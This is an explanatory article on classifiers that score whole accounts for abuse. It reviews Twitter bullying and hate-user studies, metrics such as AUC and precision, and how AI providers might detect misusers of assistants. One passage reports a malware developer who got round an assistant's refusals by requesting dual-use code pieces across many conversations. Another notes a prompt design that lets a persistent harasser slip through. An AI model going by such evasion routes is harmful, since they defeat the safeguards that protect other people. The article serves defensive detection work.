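# Flagging misusers of AI platforms with account-level abuse classifiers built from text and network features

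## What an account-level abuse classifier does

An account-level abuse classifier is a program that gives a whole account one score based on what the platform knows about it, such as what its holder writes, how often and at what hours, and which other accounts it follows or contacts. A high score means that the account resembles accounts that people have already judged abusive. Researchers built most of the published examples for social media, to find bullies, spammers and hateful users. Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude similarly need to find misusers, meaning account holders who use the assistant for purposes the company forbids because they harm others or breach its terms, without disrupting other customers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports on its *System Trust and Reporting* page that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, though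 that total can include people who only signed up from a region the company does not serve.

The holder of a social media account might reply to the same schoolteacher most evenings for two months with messages like "still posting?", "nobody asked" and "you said that last week too". A moderator who saw any one of these replies would rightly leave it up, since curt replies are common online. But sixty of them, sent to one person who has asked for them to stop, amount to harassment. A filter that reads one message at a time would miss this because the sixtieth reply is no worse than the first.

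Researchers have long defined bullying as repeated behavior. In their survey *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that definitions of cyberbullying vary but commonly include repetition and an imbalance of power, whereas researchers typically identify hate speech from a single instance. They also found that many computational studies still treat cyberbullying detection as labeling single posts offensive or harmless.

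An early Twitter study, *Mean Birds* (Chatzakou, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2017), avoided the mismatch. The researchers told their annotators that a bully repeatedly posts negative messages, at least two on the same topic, with intent to harm people who may not be able to defend themselves easily, so no single tweet could meet the definition. When the researchers checked the accounts some months later, Twitter had suspended none of those the annotators had called bullies. The researchers suggest that bullying often hides in criticism that looks innocuous and does its harm by recurring. This is a guess about why Twitter missed the accounts, but it fits the schoolteacher's case well.

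Another practical reason to judge the whole account is that the heavier sanctions apply to it. A platform can delete a single post, but to suspend someone it needs grounds that concern the account as a whole. A wrongful suspension also does more harm than a wrongly deleted post, because the person may lose years of correspondence or a tool they work with every day. Even a perfectly accurate score for an account may not show who was behind it, since one person can run several accounts and an office can share one.

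### From a definition to a decision

Building a classifier starts with a definition of abuse clear enough that two people applying it independently to the same account would mostly agree. People then read a sample of accounts and label each one. The model learns from these labels and researchers later test it against them, so a misunderstanding shared by the labellers can go unnoticed. Agreement is hard to reach when the abuse is subtle. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of mostly implicit insults on which human annotators agreed only moderately about what was harmful.

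Next, the researchers turn each account into a row of numbers, called features, that a model can work with. For the schoolteacher's tormentor, useful features might be the share of his replies that go to one person, the average time between his posts, or the proportion of his posts with a negative tone. Network features describe an account's place among other accounts, such as how many followers it has and how many of them it follows back. The researchers then train the model to find the combination of features that best separates the accounts labelled abusive from the rest. One common kind of model, the random forest, pools the results of many decision trees, each of which is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the features.

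The researchers test the trained model on labelled accounts that they kept out of training. In most published work, the training and test accounts both come from a static corpus, a fixed collection gathered once. The model gives each test account a score, say between 0 and 1. People must still choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags an account, and decide what a flag leads to.

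Academic studies tend to stop before those last choices. Chatzakou and colleagues describe a seven-step method that begins with collecting tweets and ends with classification. They recommend that a human-monitored system take over from there, but they did not build one. Kath and colleagues at Google treat detection as one stage of a cycle that continues with human review, appeals by the people affected, and audits of the system. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process that resembles this longer cycle. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff read the flagged material along with its context and any pattern over time. The staff then dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review, or ban the user, who can appeal. A published accuracy figure therefore usually covers only the classification step, not the reviewers' mistakes or the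 effects of a ban.

### Ten accounts and five measures

A small invented example is enough to define the measures the literature relies on. In it, a classifier has scored ten accounts, and careful investigation has established which are abusive.

| Account | Score | What the account is |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | abusive |
| B | 0.80 | ordinary |
| C | 0.70 | abusive |
| D | 0.55 | ordinary |
| E | 0.40 | ordinary |
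| F | 0.35 | ordinary |
| G | 0.30 | ordinary |
| H | 0.20 | ordinary |
| I | 0.10 | ordinary |
| J | 0.05 | ordinary |

Two of the ten accounts are abusive, so the prevalence of abuse is 20%. At a threshold of 0.6, the system flags A, B and C. Recall is the share of abusive accounts that are flagged, here two out of two, or 100%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, here two out of three, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary accounts that are flagged, here one out of eight, or 12.5%. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate because both depend on B, the ordinary account that was flagged. Precision counts B among the three flagged accounts, while the false positive rate counts it among the eight ordinary ones.

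If the threshold rises to 0.9, only A is flagged. Precision climbs to 100% and the false positive rate falls to zero, but recall drops to 50% because C is missed. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page on these measures, gives the example of a spam filter, where someone who would hate to lose a business email should accept more spam in the inbox. For accounts, the choice depends largely on what the flag does. If it only sends the account to a reviewer, a company can set a low threshold and accept some wasted reading. If it closes the account automatically, a threshold low enough to catch C also locks out B's owner, who did nothing wrong.

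All these figures except prevalence change with the threshold, so researchers like to have one number that doesn't, usually the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn abusive account scores higher than a randomly drawn ordinary one, with a tie counting as half. In the ten-account example, the two abusive accounts, A and C, and the eight ordinary ones make sixteen pairs of one abusive and one ordinary account. A outscores all eight ordinary accounts, and C outscores all of them except B, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. A classifier that scored accounts at random would have an AUC of about 0.5, and one that scored every abusive account above every ordinary one would have an AUC of 1.

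The name comes from the receiver operating characteristic curve, a term from wartime radar. The curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. In the example, the curve rises to a recall of one half when A is flagged, moves right by one eighth when B is flagged, rises to full recall with C, and then runs flat to the right-hand edge. The area under it is a strip one eighth wide and one half high, plus a block seven eighths wide and of full height, so the total is 1/16 + 14/16 = 15/16. Counting pairs always gives the same answer as measuring this area.

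The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table were halved, it would stay at 0.94, although a threshold of 0.6 would then flag nobody. Unlike precision, the AUC also doesn't depend on prevalence. Suppose the platform had ten copies of each ordinary account, eighty in all, and the same two abusive accounts. Recall, the false positive rate and the AUC would not change, but a threshold of 0.6 would flag ten copies of B along with the two abusive accounts, and precision would fall from 67% to 17%. Google's page therefore recommends the AUC for comparing models when the two classes are roughly equal in size. In abuse detection they are usually far from equal. Bullies and aggressors together made up about 8% of the Twitter users that Chatzakou and colleagues had labelled. On a service with many millions of customers, even a small false positive rate means that many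 innocent people are flagged.

### The social platform and the assistant

On a social platform, the abuser needs an audience or a target, and both are on the platform. The target can read abusive replies and report them, as can anyone else who opens the thread. These reports can be good evidence. Chatzakou and colleagues cite a study of the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers in which human annotators confirmed that users' reports of abusive content were overwhelmingly correct. The platform also records who follows whom, and a bully's position in that network may differ from other users'. Outsiders could see much of this too. Twitter gave researchers free access to a 1% sample of all public tweets, which is probably a large part of why so much of the literature is about Twitter.

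A conversation with an AI assistant involves only one person, so no other user sees it and can report abuse. If the account holder is drafting messages for a fraud, the people who will receive them are on another service and cannot report them in ChatGPT. Their complaints reach OpenAI indirectly, if at all. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodia-based scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The company also cannot easily find out what happened after a conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a collection of cases, states that investigators could not independently verify any activity by one malware developer outside OpenAI's own service.

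Unlike a social platform, an AI provider has a record of both the request and the answer. It can tell what the person wanted, whether the assistant refused, and what the person tried after a refusal. The assistant refused the malware developer's requests for plainly malicious code, so the developer mostly asked for building blocks that also have legitimate uses, returning to the same code in conversation after conversation. The safeguard on single messages thus helped produce a pattern that is visible only in the account's history. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on misuse spread over many sessions, comes to a similar view of safeguards that start afresh with each conversation.

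Much of what misusers ask for is ordinary work. In its case collection, OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, that could serve either a crime or legitimate work. Even an account full of scam messages is weak evidence of misuse by itself, since OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. Many of the accounts that handle such messages must therefore belong to intended victims checking what they have received, and a classifier that used only the text would flag them along with the scammers.

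The misusers are also a more mixed group than Twitter's bullies. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists the seven areas covered by Anthropic's threat report of September 2026. Some banned users were hacking, swindling people, spreading covert propaganda, spying on people, designing conventional weapons or misusing biology. The seventh area is illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. One set of features probably would not pick out both a romance scammer and a rival laboratory.

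*Mean Birds* reported an AUC above 0.9 on Twitter data, and so did a larger follow-up, *Detecting Cyberbullying and Cyberaggression in Social Media* (Chatzakou, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2019). These results make the method attractive for AI assistants, but parts of it would need replacing, since an assistant's users have no followers to count. Even if the adapted method works, it might not reach the same AUC, because the published figures come from static corpora of old accounts, whose holders had no reason to dodge a classifier that did not yet exist. A misuser who has lost one account to a ban has good reason to behave differently on the next.

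## Two Twitter studies, step by step

*Mean Birds*, by Chatzakou and colleagues, reports an AUC of 0.907 for a random forest that sorted 888 Twitter accounts from the summer of 2016. Soon afterwards, in *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* (2018), Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues reached 0.954 by also giving their model what each account's neighbors had written. Both studies are dated, since Twitter has become X and the researchers' language tools are several generations old. But both groups published enough detail for a reader to check the AUCs, and they measured many of the same features, with opposite results on several.

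### The Gamergate accounts and their labels

Chatzakou and colleagues collected about 1.6 million tweets between June and August 2016. One million were a random sample, and the rest carried #GamerGate or one of 308 other hashtags that had appeared with it in a tweet. Gamergate started as a dispute about video game journalism and grew into a harassment campaign against women in the games industry, with threats of rape and murder, so the researchers expected to find plenty of abusers there. With a random sample alone, annotators would have had to read many harmless accounts to find each bully.

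The researchers then removed the obvious spammers: users who averaged more than five hashtags per tweet, and users whose tweets were near-copies of one another. They measured similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one tweet into another. About 5% of users had an average similarity above 0.8, the cutoff for removal.

Because bullying is repeated, the researchers wanted annotators to see tweets in sequence. They left out people who had tweeted fewer than five times in the three months and divided everyone else's tweets into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than eight hours. Some sessions had over 2,000 tweets, too many for a paid worker to read, so they split the long ones into batches of five to ten. In trial runs, workers had agreed more often on batches of that size than on batches of exactly five or of up to twenty.

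They also discarded sessions with fewer than five tweets, so the method could only find bullies who tweeted in bursts. The man who sends a schoolteacher one curt reply each evening leaves about 24 hours between tweets. If he tweeted nothing else, each of his sixty replies would form its own session, and they would discard all sixty.

This left 1,500 batches, half from the Gamergate sample and half from the random one. The researchers recruited 834 workers through CrowdFlower, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and five workers read each batch along with the account's profile description. They chose among four labels. An aggressor had posted at least one negative tweet or retweet intended to harm or insult others. A bully had done so repeatedly on the same topic, against people who might not easily defend themselves. A spammer had posted advertising or something more suspicious, such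 as phishing. Everyone else was labeled normal. At least three workers agreed on 1,303 batches, and their choice became the account's label. The 2019 follow-up by Chatzakou and colleagues, *Detecting Cyberbullying and Cyberaggression in Social Media*, reports 58 bullies, 43 aggressors, 415 spammers and 787 normal users.

The workers found the task hard. The researchers report an agreement of 0.54, which the follow-up describes as Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky agreement:

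kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.54, which would count as moderate, is probably the raw agreement before any correction for chance. The follow-up reports that all five workers agreed on 15% of the labeled batches, four on 37% and only three on 48%. Two workers picked at random from the same batch would therefore agree between 52% and 56% of the time. Chance agreement among four labels is at least 25%, so kappa cannot have been higher than about 0.42.

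Each worker also judged one of three control batches that the researchers had labeled themselves. Workers gave the expected answer 66.5% of the time overall, but the rate was 84% for spam, 61% for aggression and 54% for bullying. If each worker is right 54% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority of five will be right about 57% of the time. The bullying control may have been an unusually hard case. Still, many real bullies probably received another label, and we don't know how many of the 58 users labeled as bullies were labeled correctly.

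### Thirty features, of which eighteen survived

Chatzakou and colleagues computed thirty features for each account. Ten describe the user's profile and activity, such as account age, the number of posts, the typical time between posts and the number of lists (collections of accounts on a topic) the user subscribed to. Nine describe the text, including the average number of hashtags and links per tweet, use of capital letters, and scores for sentiment, hate words and curse words.

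The remaining eleven are network features. To compute them, the researchers collected the labeled accounts' followers and the people those accounts followed, whom Twitter calls friends, then extended the network one step further. It came to about 1.2 million users and 1.9 million links. Some features are counts of followers and friends, or the ratio of the two. Reciprocity measures how often an account follows its followers back. The clustering coefficient measures how much an account's contacts are linked to one another. Hub, authority and eigenvector scores measure centrality in different ways, and are high for accounts linked to other well-linked accounts. To represent the imbalance of power in bullying, the researchers also compared each user's ratio of followers to friends with the ratios of the people that user mentioned.

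They then dropped twelve of the thirty features because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two groups' distributions, showed that they did little to separate the classes. Dropping the verified badge and the default profile picture is unsurprising. But the twelve also included features most people would have tried first: the hate-word score, the curse-word score, the emotion scores and the average meaning of the user's words. Bullies in this sample did not swear or express anger significantly more than normal users did. With only 58 bullies, the test could easily have missed a modest difference, but a filter built on angry words would probably have done badly here.

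The features that did separate the groups mostly described users' habits. The median bully subscribed to 24 lists, compared with 74 for the median normal user. Bullies and aggressors posted in quick bursts. They used more hashtags than normal users (a median of 2.9 per tweet, against 1.25) and posted more links. Bullies had fewer followers and friends than the other groups, but their ties were more often mutual.

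The researchers ranked the surviving features by information gain, which measures how much a feature's value reduces uncertainty about an account's label:

information gain = H(label) − H(label, given the feature)

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of accounts with each label. Entropy is 1.58 bits if three labels are equally common. Without the spammers, it is only 0.62 bits in this dataset because nearly all the accounts are normal. The ratio of followers to friends ranked first, followed by the number of friends, the number of followers, the time between posts and reciprocity. Network features took six of the top twelve places and about 59% of the twelve features' combined score, while hashtags and links, the only text features on the list, had about 10%. These shares somewhat exaggerate the network's importance because information gain is calculated for each feature separately,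 even though the ratio of followers to friends can be worked out from the other two counts.

### What the 0.907 covers

The classifier was a random forest of ten trees. The researchers tested it by cross-validation. They divided the labeled accounts into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and rotated until every part had been the test set. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

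With all four classes in the data, the overall AUC was 0.815 and the accuracy 73%. To reach 0.907 the researchers took out the 415 accounts that the workers had labeled spam, almost a third of the total, and ran the experiment again. The headline figure therefore assumes that a perfect spam filter has already run. These are the results without spammers:

| Class | Accounts | Precision | Recall | AUC |
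|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | 58 | 0.555 | 0.609 | 0.912 |
| Aggressor | 43 | 0.304 | 0.114 | 0.812 |
| Normal | 787 | 0.951 | 0.976 | 0.911 |
| Weighted average | 888 | 0.899 | 0.917 | 0.907 |

The bottom row weights each class by its size, and normal users make up 89% of the total, so the overall recall of 91.7% mostly reflects how well the model recognizes normal accounts. The model found about 35 of the 58 bullies, but it also labeled about 28 other accounts as bullies. It found only about five of the 43 aggressors.

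Accuracy has the same weakness. The researchers report 91.08%, but a program that labeled every account "normal" would be right on 787 of the 888 accounts, or 88.6%. The random forest was right on about 22 more accounts, although unlike that program it did identify some abusers.

For aggressors, the model has a recall of 11% and an AUC of 0.812. The AUC is high because it depends on the order of the scores, and most aggressors scored higher on aggression than most other accounts. Recall is low because it depends on the label the model chose, and for most aggressors another class scored higher still. Chatzakou and colleagues attribute the good AUC to the low false positive rate of 1.35%, but a model can easily achieve a low rate at one threshold by flagging very few accounts. A lower threshold would have flagged more aggressors and also more innocent people.

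Because abusive accounts were so scarce, the researchers also tried balancing the data. They set aside a tenth of the accounts for testing, then removed some of the rest and added synthetic abusive accounts until the three classes were about equal. A program makes the synthetic accounts by blending the features of similar real ones. Recall was 66.7% for bullies and 40% for aggressors, much higher for aggressors than without balancing. However, the reported percentages fit a test set of exactly 80 accounts, in which the model found four of six bullies and two of five aggressors. Finding one more aggressor would have raised recall for that class to 60%, so the test set is too small to show whether balancing helped. The overall AUC fell to 0.817.

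### The follow-up, and what Twitter did

In the follow-up, Chatzakou and colleagues kept the same labeled accounts and raised the number of features to 38, adding parts of speech, sentence length, word length and counts of mentions and retweets. They used a forest of 100 trees and compared it with several other models, including a neural network that took both the tweet text and the features as input.

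This did not improve the three-class result. Without spammers, the larger forest had a weighted AUC of 0.871, lower than in the original paper, and still found only 13% of the aggressors. It almost certainly classified another 60% of them as normal users. According to the paper's text, it classified that 60% as bullies, but the columns of the table behind this claim seem to be mislabeled. Read literally, the table would also mean that the model classified 98% of normal users as bullies. The AUC rose above 0.9 again, to 0.911, only when the researchers merged bullies and aggressors into a single "offensive" class and left out spam.

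The other models mostly reduced one kind of error by making more of another. The neural network found 30% of the aggressors, but only 13% of the accounts it flagged as aggressors had that label. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, found 89% of the bullies by labeling almost everybody an abuser, and it recognized just 15% of normal users as normal.

The ranking of features also changed. *Mean Birds* ranked account age tenth of twelve features after spam was removed from the data. The follow-up ranked it first for the same accounts and labels. The researchers may have computed the feature differently or grouped its values into different ranges. Whatever the reason, a ranking that can change this much is weak evidence about which features matter.

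The follow-up's most interesting addition is a record of the share of each group that Twitter had suspended. The researchers checked the accounts at three points, and the shares grew as follows.

| Label | Suspended by Nov 2016 | Suspended by Dec 2017 | Suspended by Sept 2018 | Deleted by user by Sept 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | 0% | 6.9% | 55.2% | 39.7% |
| Aggressor | 14.0% | 23.3% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
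| Spammer | 20.7% | 37.4% | 38.8% | 11.6% |
| Normal | 7.8% | 14.6% | 22.1% | 9.0% |

By September 2018 only three of the 58 bullies still had active accounts. Chatzakou and colleagues take this as support for their labels, and it is some support, since Twitter suspended bullies at two and a half times the rate of normal users. But Twitter also suspended 174 accounts labeled normal, compared with 54 labeled abusive. It suspends accounts that send spam or have been hijacked, too, and two years is long enough for people to break other rules. In random samples of 10,000 accounts from each of the researchers' collections, Twitter had suspended 12.3% of those tweeting about the NBA, the American basketball league, and 11.3% of those tweeting about Gamergate. Basketball fans are unlikely to be the more abusive group, and the researchers suspect spam.

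They then trained a random forest to predict whether each of the 1,303 accounts would be active, deleted or suspended in September 2018. They report an AUC of 0.995, and the model correctly identified 82% of the suspended accounts and 87% of the deleted ones. Such a high AUC is suspicious because the model was predicting decisions made up to two years after the tweets, using much the same features that had failed to identify most aggressors. The reported recall figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives an overall recall of 97.7%, but the average of the recalls for each status, weighted by the number of accounts with that status in September 2018, is about 93%. Until someone explains the difference, the 0.995 is weak evidence of the model's performance.

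### Hateful users and the retweet graph

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to find people who endorse hatred of a group, whether or not they attack anyone in particular. They did not want to search by hashtag or slur, since that finds only the people who use those words. One example is a tweet saying that something "should have happened long ago". The tweet contains no hateful word, but an account with white-supremacist imagery in its profile posted it in reply to a tweet about the Holocaust.

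In October 2017 the researchers followed retweets from user to user on Twitter, with occasional random jumps, until they had collected 100,386 users, about 2.3 million retweet links and up to 200 recent tweets from each user. A random sample of these accounts would have contained very few hateful ones to label, so they first scored users by their own language and by whom they had retweeted. Every user who had used any of 23 terms that rarely occur outside hate speech, such as "holohoax", started with a score of 1, and everyone else started with 0. In each round, a user's new score was the average of their own score and the scores of everyone they had retweeted. Someone who had never used the terms but had retweeted three people, two of whom had, would move from 0 to (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 in the first round.

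The researchers stopped after two rounds because with enough rounds all the scores converge to the same value. They then divided the scores into four bands and drew up to 1,500 users from each. The sample therefore included people who had never used a listed term but often retweeted those who had, as well as people with no such connection.

Three crowd workers judged each of 4,972 accounts, and up to five did if they disagreed. They saw the whole profile and decided whether the account endorsed content that humiliates or insults a group, or supported narratives such as Holocaust denial. The workers labeled 544 users (about 11%) as hateful. By the middle of January 2018, Twitter had suspended 96 of these users (17.6%) and 40 of the more than 4,400 normal users (0.9%). The rate for hateful users was about 20 times as high, which gives the labels some support. For the Gamergate bullies the ratio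 was about two and a half, though over two years instead of three months.

About 41% of hateful users' retweets went to other hateful users, which Ribeiro and colleagues calculate is 71 times what would be expected from the number of hateful users in the graph. This suggested that a model should also use information about an account's neighbors, so the researchers used GraphSAGE.

### How GraphSAGE uses the neighbors

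Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec introduced GraphSAGE in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017) as a general way to describe a point in a network by its surroundings. Each account starts with a row of numbers, its own features. The program draws a fixed-size random sample of the account's neighbors and combines their rows into one, for instance by averaging. It places the result next to the account's own row, multiplies the doubled row by a set of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The output is the account's new row:

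new row = f(W × [own row, combined row of sampled neighbors])

Suppose each account had one feature, the hostility of its tweets on a scale from 0 to 1. An account scores 0.2, and three sampled neighbors score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which average to 0.8. With a weight of 0.3 on the account and 0.7 on its neighbors, the result before the nonlinear step is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. The account now looks fairly hostile, mostly because of the accounts it retweets.

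The program does this for every account, then repeats it. In the second round, the neighbors' rows already contain information about their own neighbors, so the account's final row reflects accounts two steps away. Hamilton and colleagues used two rounds with samples of 25 and 10, so the program uses at most 250 accounts at the second step, however many neighbors an account has. A final layer turns the row into a probability, and training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the known labels. The neighbors don't need labels. Because the program learns weights for combining rows, rather than a separate row for each account, it can score an account that joined after training.

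Ribeiro and colleagues compared GraphSAGE with two methods that use data from one account at a time. The better of the two, gradient-boosted trees, builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They tried both methods with text alone, represented as the average of the numerical codes for the user's words, and with text plus "user" features, which were counts of tweets, followers and favorites, and measures of centrality.

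| Model | Input | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | text | 84.4% | 52.0 | 88.4 |
| Boosted trees | text and user features | 84.6% | 52.0 | 88.4 |
| GraphSAGE | text | 90.3% | 65.9 | 94.9 |
| GraphSAGE | text and user features | 90.9% | 67.0 | 95.4 |

The paper gives the AUC as a percentage, so 95.4 is the same as 0.954. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. If P and R were equal, an F1 of 67 would mean that a third of the flagged users were not hateful and that the model missed a third of the hateful ones. A classifier can make that many mistakes and still have an AUC of 95. Accuracy is again a poor guide, since a program that always answered "normal" would score 89%, more than the boosted trees and nearly as much as GraphSAGE.

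For the boosted trees, the user features added nothing to the AUC or F1, which is surprising because such features ranked highest in *Mean Birds*. They included the account's centrality in the retweet graph, which did not help even though knowing what the people around a user wrote helped a lot. The researchers had used the same retweet graph to choose which accounts to label, which may make GraphSAGE look better than it is. But GraphSAGE also did better than boosted trees at identifying users whom Twitter had suspended, with an AUC of 93.3 against 88.6, and those labels did not depend on the researchers' sampling or on crowd workers.

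### Why the features disagree

The two groups measured several of the same habits, and their abusers looked quite different.

| Feature | Chatzakou and colleagues: bullies and aggressors, compared with normal users | Ribeiro and colleagues: hateful users, compared with normal users |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | older | newer |
| Centrality | lower for bullies | higher at the median |
| Hashtags per tweet | more | fewer |
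| Links per tweet | more | fewer |
| Time between posts | shorter | shorter |
| Followers | fewer for bullies | fewer |

The way Chatzakou and colleagues gathered their accounts is the most likely explanation for three of the four conflicts. Of the 101 abusive accounts, 95% came from the Gamergate sample, while half of all batches came from the random sample. A feature that separates people who join hashtag discussions from random users would therefore seem to separate abusers from normal users. The follow-up allows a check because it also includes tweets about the NBA. The NBA accounts were much like the Gamergate accounts in age, hashtags and links. They were 997 days old on average, compared with 983 for Gamergate accounts and 834 for random ones. They averaged 3.3 hashtags per tweet, compared with 3.5 for Gamergate accounts and 2.0 for random ones, and 0.94 links per tweet, compared with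 1.00 and 0.54. So older accounts and more hashtags and links may be signs of taking part in a popular topic on Twitter and have little to do with abuse.

Gamergate participants had more followers than random users, with a median of 490 against 120, but the labeled bullies had fewer followers than normal users. The labels therefore seem to reflect a difference in follower counts that the choice of sample would not produce.

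Ribeiro and colleagues sampled users through retweets rather than by hashtag or topic. In an earlier workshop paper, *Like Sheep Among Wolves* (2018), Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues point out that spammers use trending hashtags, so a sample drawn from retweets should contain fewer spammers. They acknowledge that it should also contain fewer hateful users who do the same. Their finding that hateful users post few hashtags may therefore be partly a result of how they sampled.

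The labels also differ. A bully persecutes someone, whereas a hateful user in the second study may never address a victim. Workers read five to ten tweets in one study and up to 200 in the other, which matters because even people who post hatred mostly post about other things. Among the 73,136 users in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), hateful posts made up 0.5% of the median user's activity. If those posts were spread randomly, a batch of ten would contain at least one about 5% of the time, and a set of 200 about 63% of the time. Short batches identify people who were abusive in a burst, while a full profile also reveals those who are occasionally hateful.

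An account's centrality depends on which graph is used. Chatzakou and colleagues measured it among followers and friends, and Ribeiro and colleagues among retweets. Someone who retweets hundreds of people can be central in a retweet graph while hardly anyone follows them. The comparison between hateful and normal users also depends on whether it uses the median or the mean. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the median hateful user was more central than the median normal user. But they found no hateful user among the 970 most central accounts, and these few celebrities raise the mean for normal users above that for hateful ones.

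Account age may also depend on how readily the platform bans users. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that hateful users had newer accounts because Twitter banned them more often. In 2016, by contrast, Twitter had not suspended any of the Gamergate bullies months after their tweets. If this is right, the same kind of person would have a newer account on a strict platform than on a lenient one.

A classifier trained on the 2016 accounts would thus tend to rate new accounts as less likely to be abusive, while one trained on the 2017 accounts would rate them as more likely to be. An AI company that copied either rule would be guessing. It could reasonably measure the same features, but it would have to learn the direction and weight of each one from its own labeled accounts. Short gaps between posts and small followings were linked to abuse in the same direction in both studies, so they are slightly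 more likely to be useful elsewhere. However, two samples from one platform are weak evidence, and users of an AI assistant have no followers.

### Later work on whole accounts

In *You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2021) tested how much the graph adds by running a dozen or so models on Ribeiro and colleagues' labeled accounts. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hateful users and the F1 for normal ones. With most of the labels available for training, the best text-only model scored 0.758, the best graph-only model 0.779, and the best model using both 0.787. The graph helped, but combining it with text was barely better than using the graph alone. With only 5% of the labels, the combined model had a larger advantage over the text model, scoring 0.780 compared with 0.715.

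Das and colleagues also tested how much their combined model relied on a user's connections. On accounts from Gab, a loosely moderated social network, they replaced each hateful user's text with the average text of non-hateful users and left the follower links unchanged. The model still flagged 51% of the hateful users it had correctly identified before. A model like this can catch people who avoid incriminating words, but it could also wrongly flag an ordinary user, such as a journalist, who follows many extremists. It also tends to miss hateful users who have few links to other hateful users.

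When the researchers trained the models on Gab and tested them on Twitter, the graph-based model, which uses neighborhood patterns, had a macro-F1 of 0.74 and the text model 0.58. The text model apparently did worse because Twitter users often use offensive words without hateful intent. When the models were trained on Twitter and tested on Gab, the text model was slightly better, at 0.77 against 0.75.

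Other groups have changed the information used to describe each user. *X-posing Free Speech* (2024) mentions a model by Qian and colleagues that compares a person's past posts with similar posts by others, and one by Irani and colleagues that adds the topics a user writes about. *Graph Neural Networks for Antisocial Behavior Detection on Twitter* (2023) builds graphs from text to find people who spread hate speech, which could be useful on platforms where users don't follow each other.

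Large language models have since made it possible to learn more from the text of a post. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) tested how well a range of models could tell whether single posts were antisemitic. The best, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 83%. Adding the author's name and username helped most of the older models, which hints that newer ones need less information from outside the post. But names are much weaker evidence than a history of behavior, so this doesn't show that account-level information is no longer useful.

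A language model can also read the history directly. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026), which concerns a social network for AI agents, uses one prompt to have a model judge each post separately. A second prompt gives the model an account's whole posting history and asks it to group the posts by intent and label each group benign or malicious. This method needs no follower data or hand-made features. But the second prompt also tells the model to treat posts without moderation notes as weak evidence of harmlessness. That would help the schoolteacher's harasser, whose replies would each pass the first check.

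## Deciding which AI accounts count as misusers, and labelling them

The Twitter researchers had to write their own definitions of a bully and a hateful user, but a company that runs an AI assistant already publishes rules for its customers, so the obvious definition of a misuser is someone who has broken them. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later.

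### What the policies forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid mostly the same serious harms to other people, including malicious hacking, weapons development, fraud, harassment, the sexual exploitation of children and interference in elections. OpenAI also forbids political campaigning, lobbying and real-money gambling, while Anthropic forbids erotic chats and sustained cruelty toward its models. On a plain reading, a volunteer who drafts a leaflet for a candidate breaks only OpenAI's rules, and an adult who writes erotica breaks only Anthropic's. A company would therefore need to check another company's labels before training on them.

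Other rules mainly protect the company's business. Anthropic forbids customers to resell access, to use Claude from regions it does not serve, or to share an account with someone it has banned. OpenAI requires its approval before a service passes its models on to other people. An engineer who signs up from an unsupported country to debug a payroll program breaks Anthropic's rules without harming anyone. Anthropic (2026) enforces its usage policy, terms of service and regional rules together, and reports 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. The total for the next six months was nearly eight times as high. These totals alone don't separate harmless rule-breakers from criminals, or show how much of the rise came from people doing harm.

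Distillation, which means training a rival model on an assistant's answers, is harder to classify and probably needs its own label. It looks like a commercial breach, but OpenAI argues that the new model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) treats it as a harm, alongside surveillance and weapons.

The rules also apply to people who may harm themselves. Anthropic's prohibition on facilitating suicide includes "soliciting methods", so under a literal reading, someone in despair who asks about methods has broken a rule. That person needs help, and training a classifier to group them with fraudsters would be a bad mistake.

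### Four definitions of a misuser

There are still good reasons to define misuse as breach of a written policy. Customers can read the rule beforehand and dispute the label afterwards, and reviewers have a text to apply. But the text changes. OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021, though some are only copy edits. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the latest version added the approval requirement for services that pass on access. Such a service might have complied with the policy in October and been in breach by December without changing what it did. Anthropic (2025) similarly added a section on hacking in September 2025. Reviewers therefore need to record, with each label, which version of the policy they applied.

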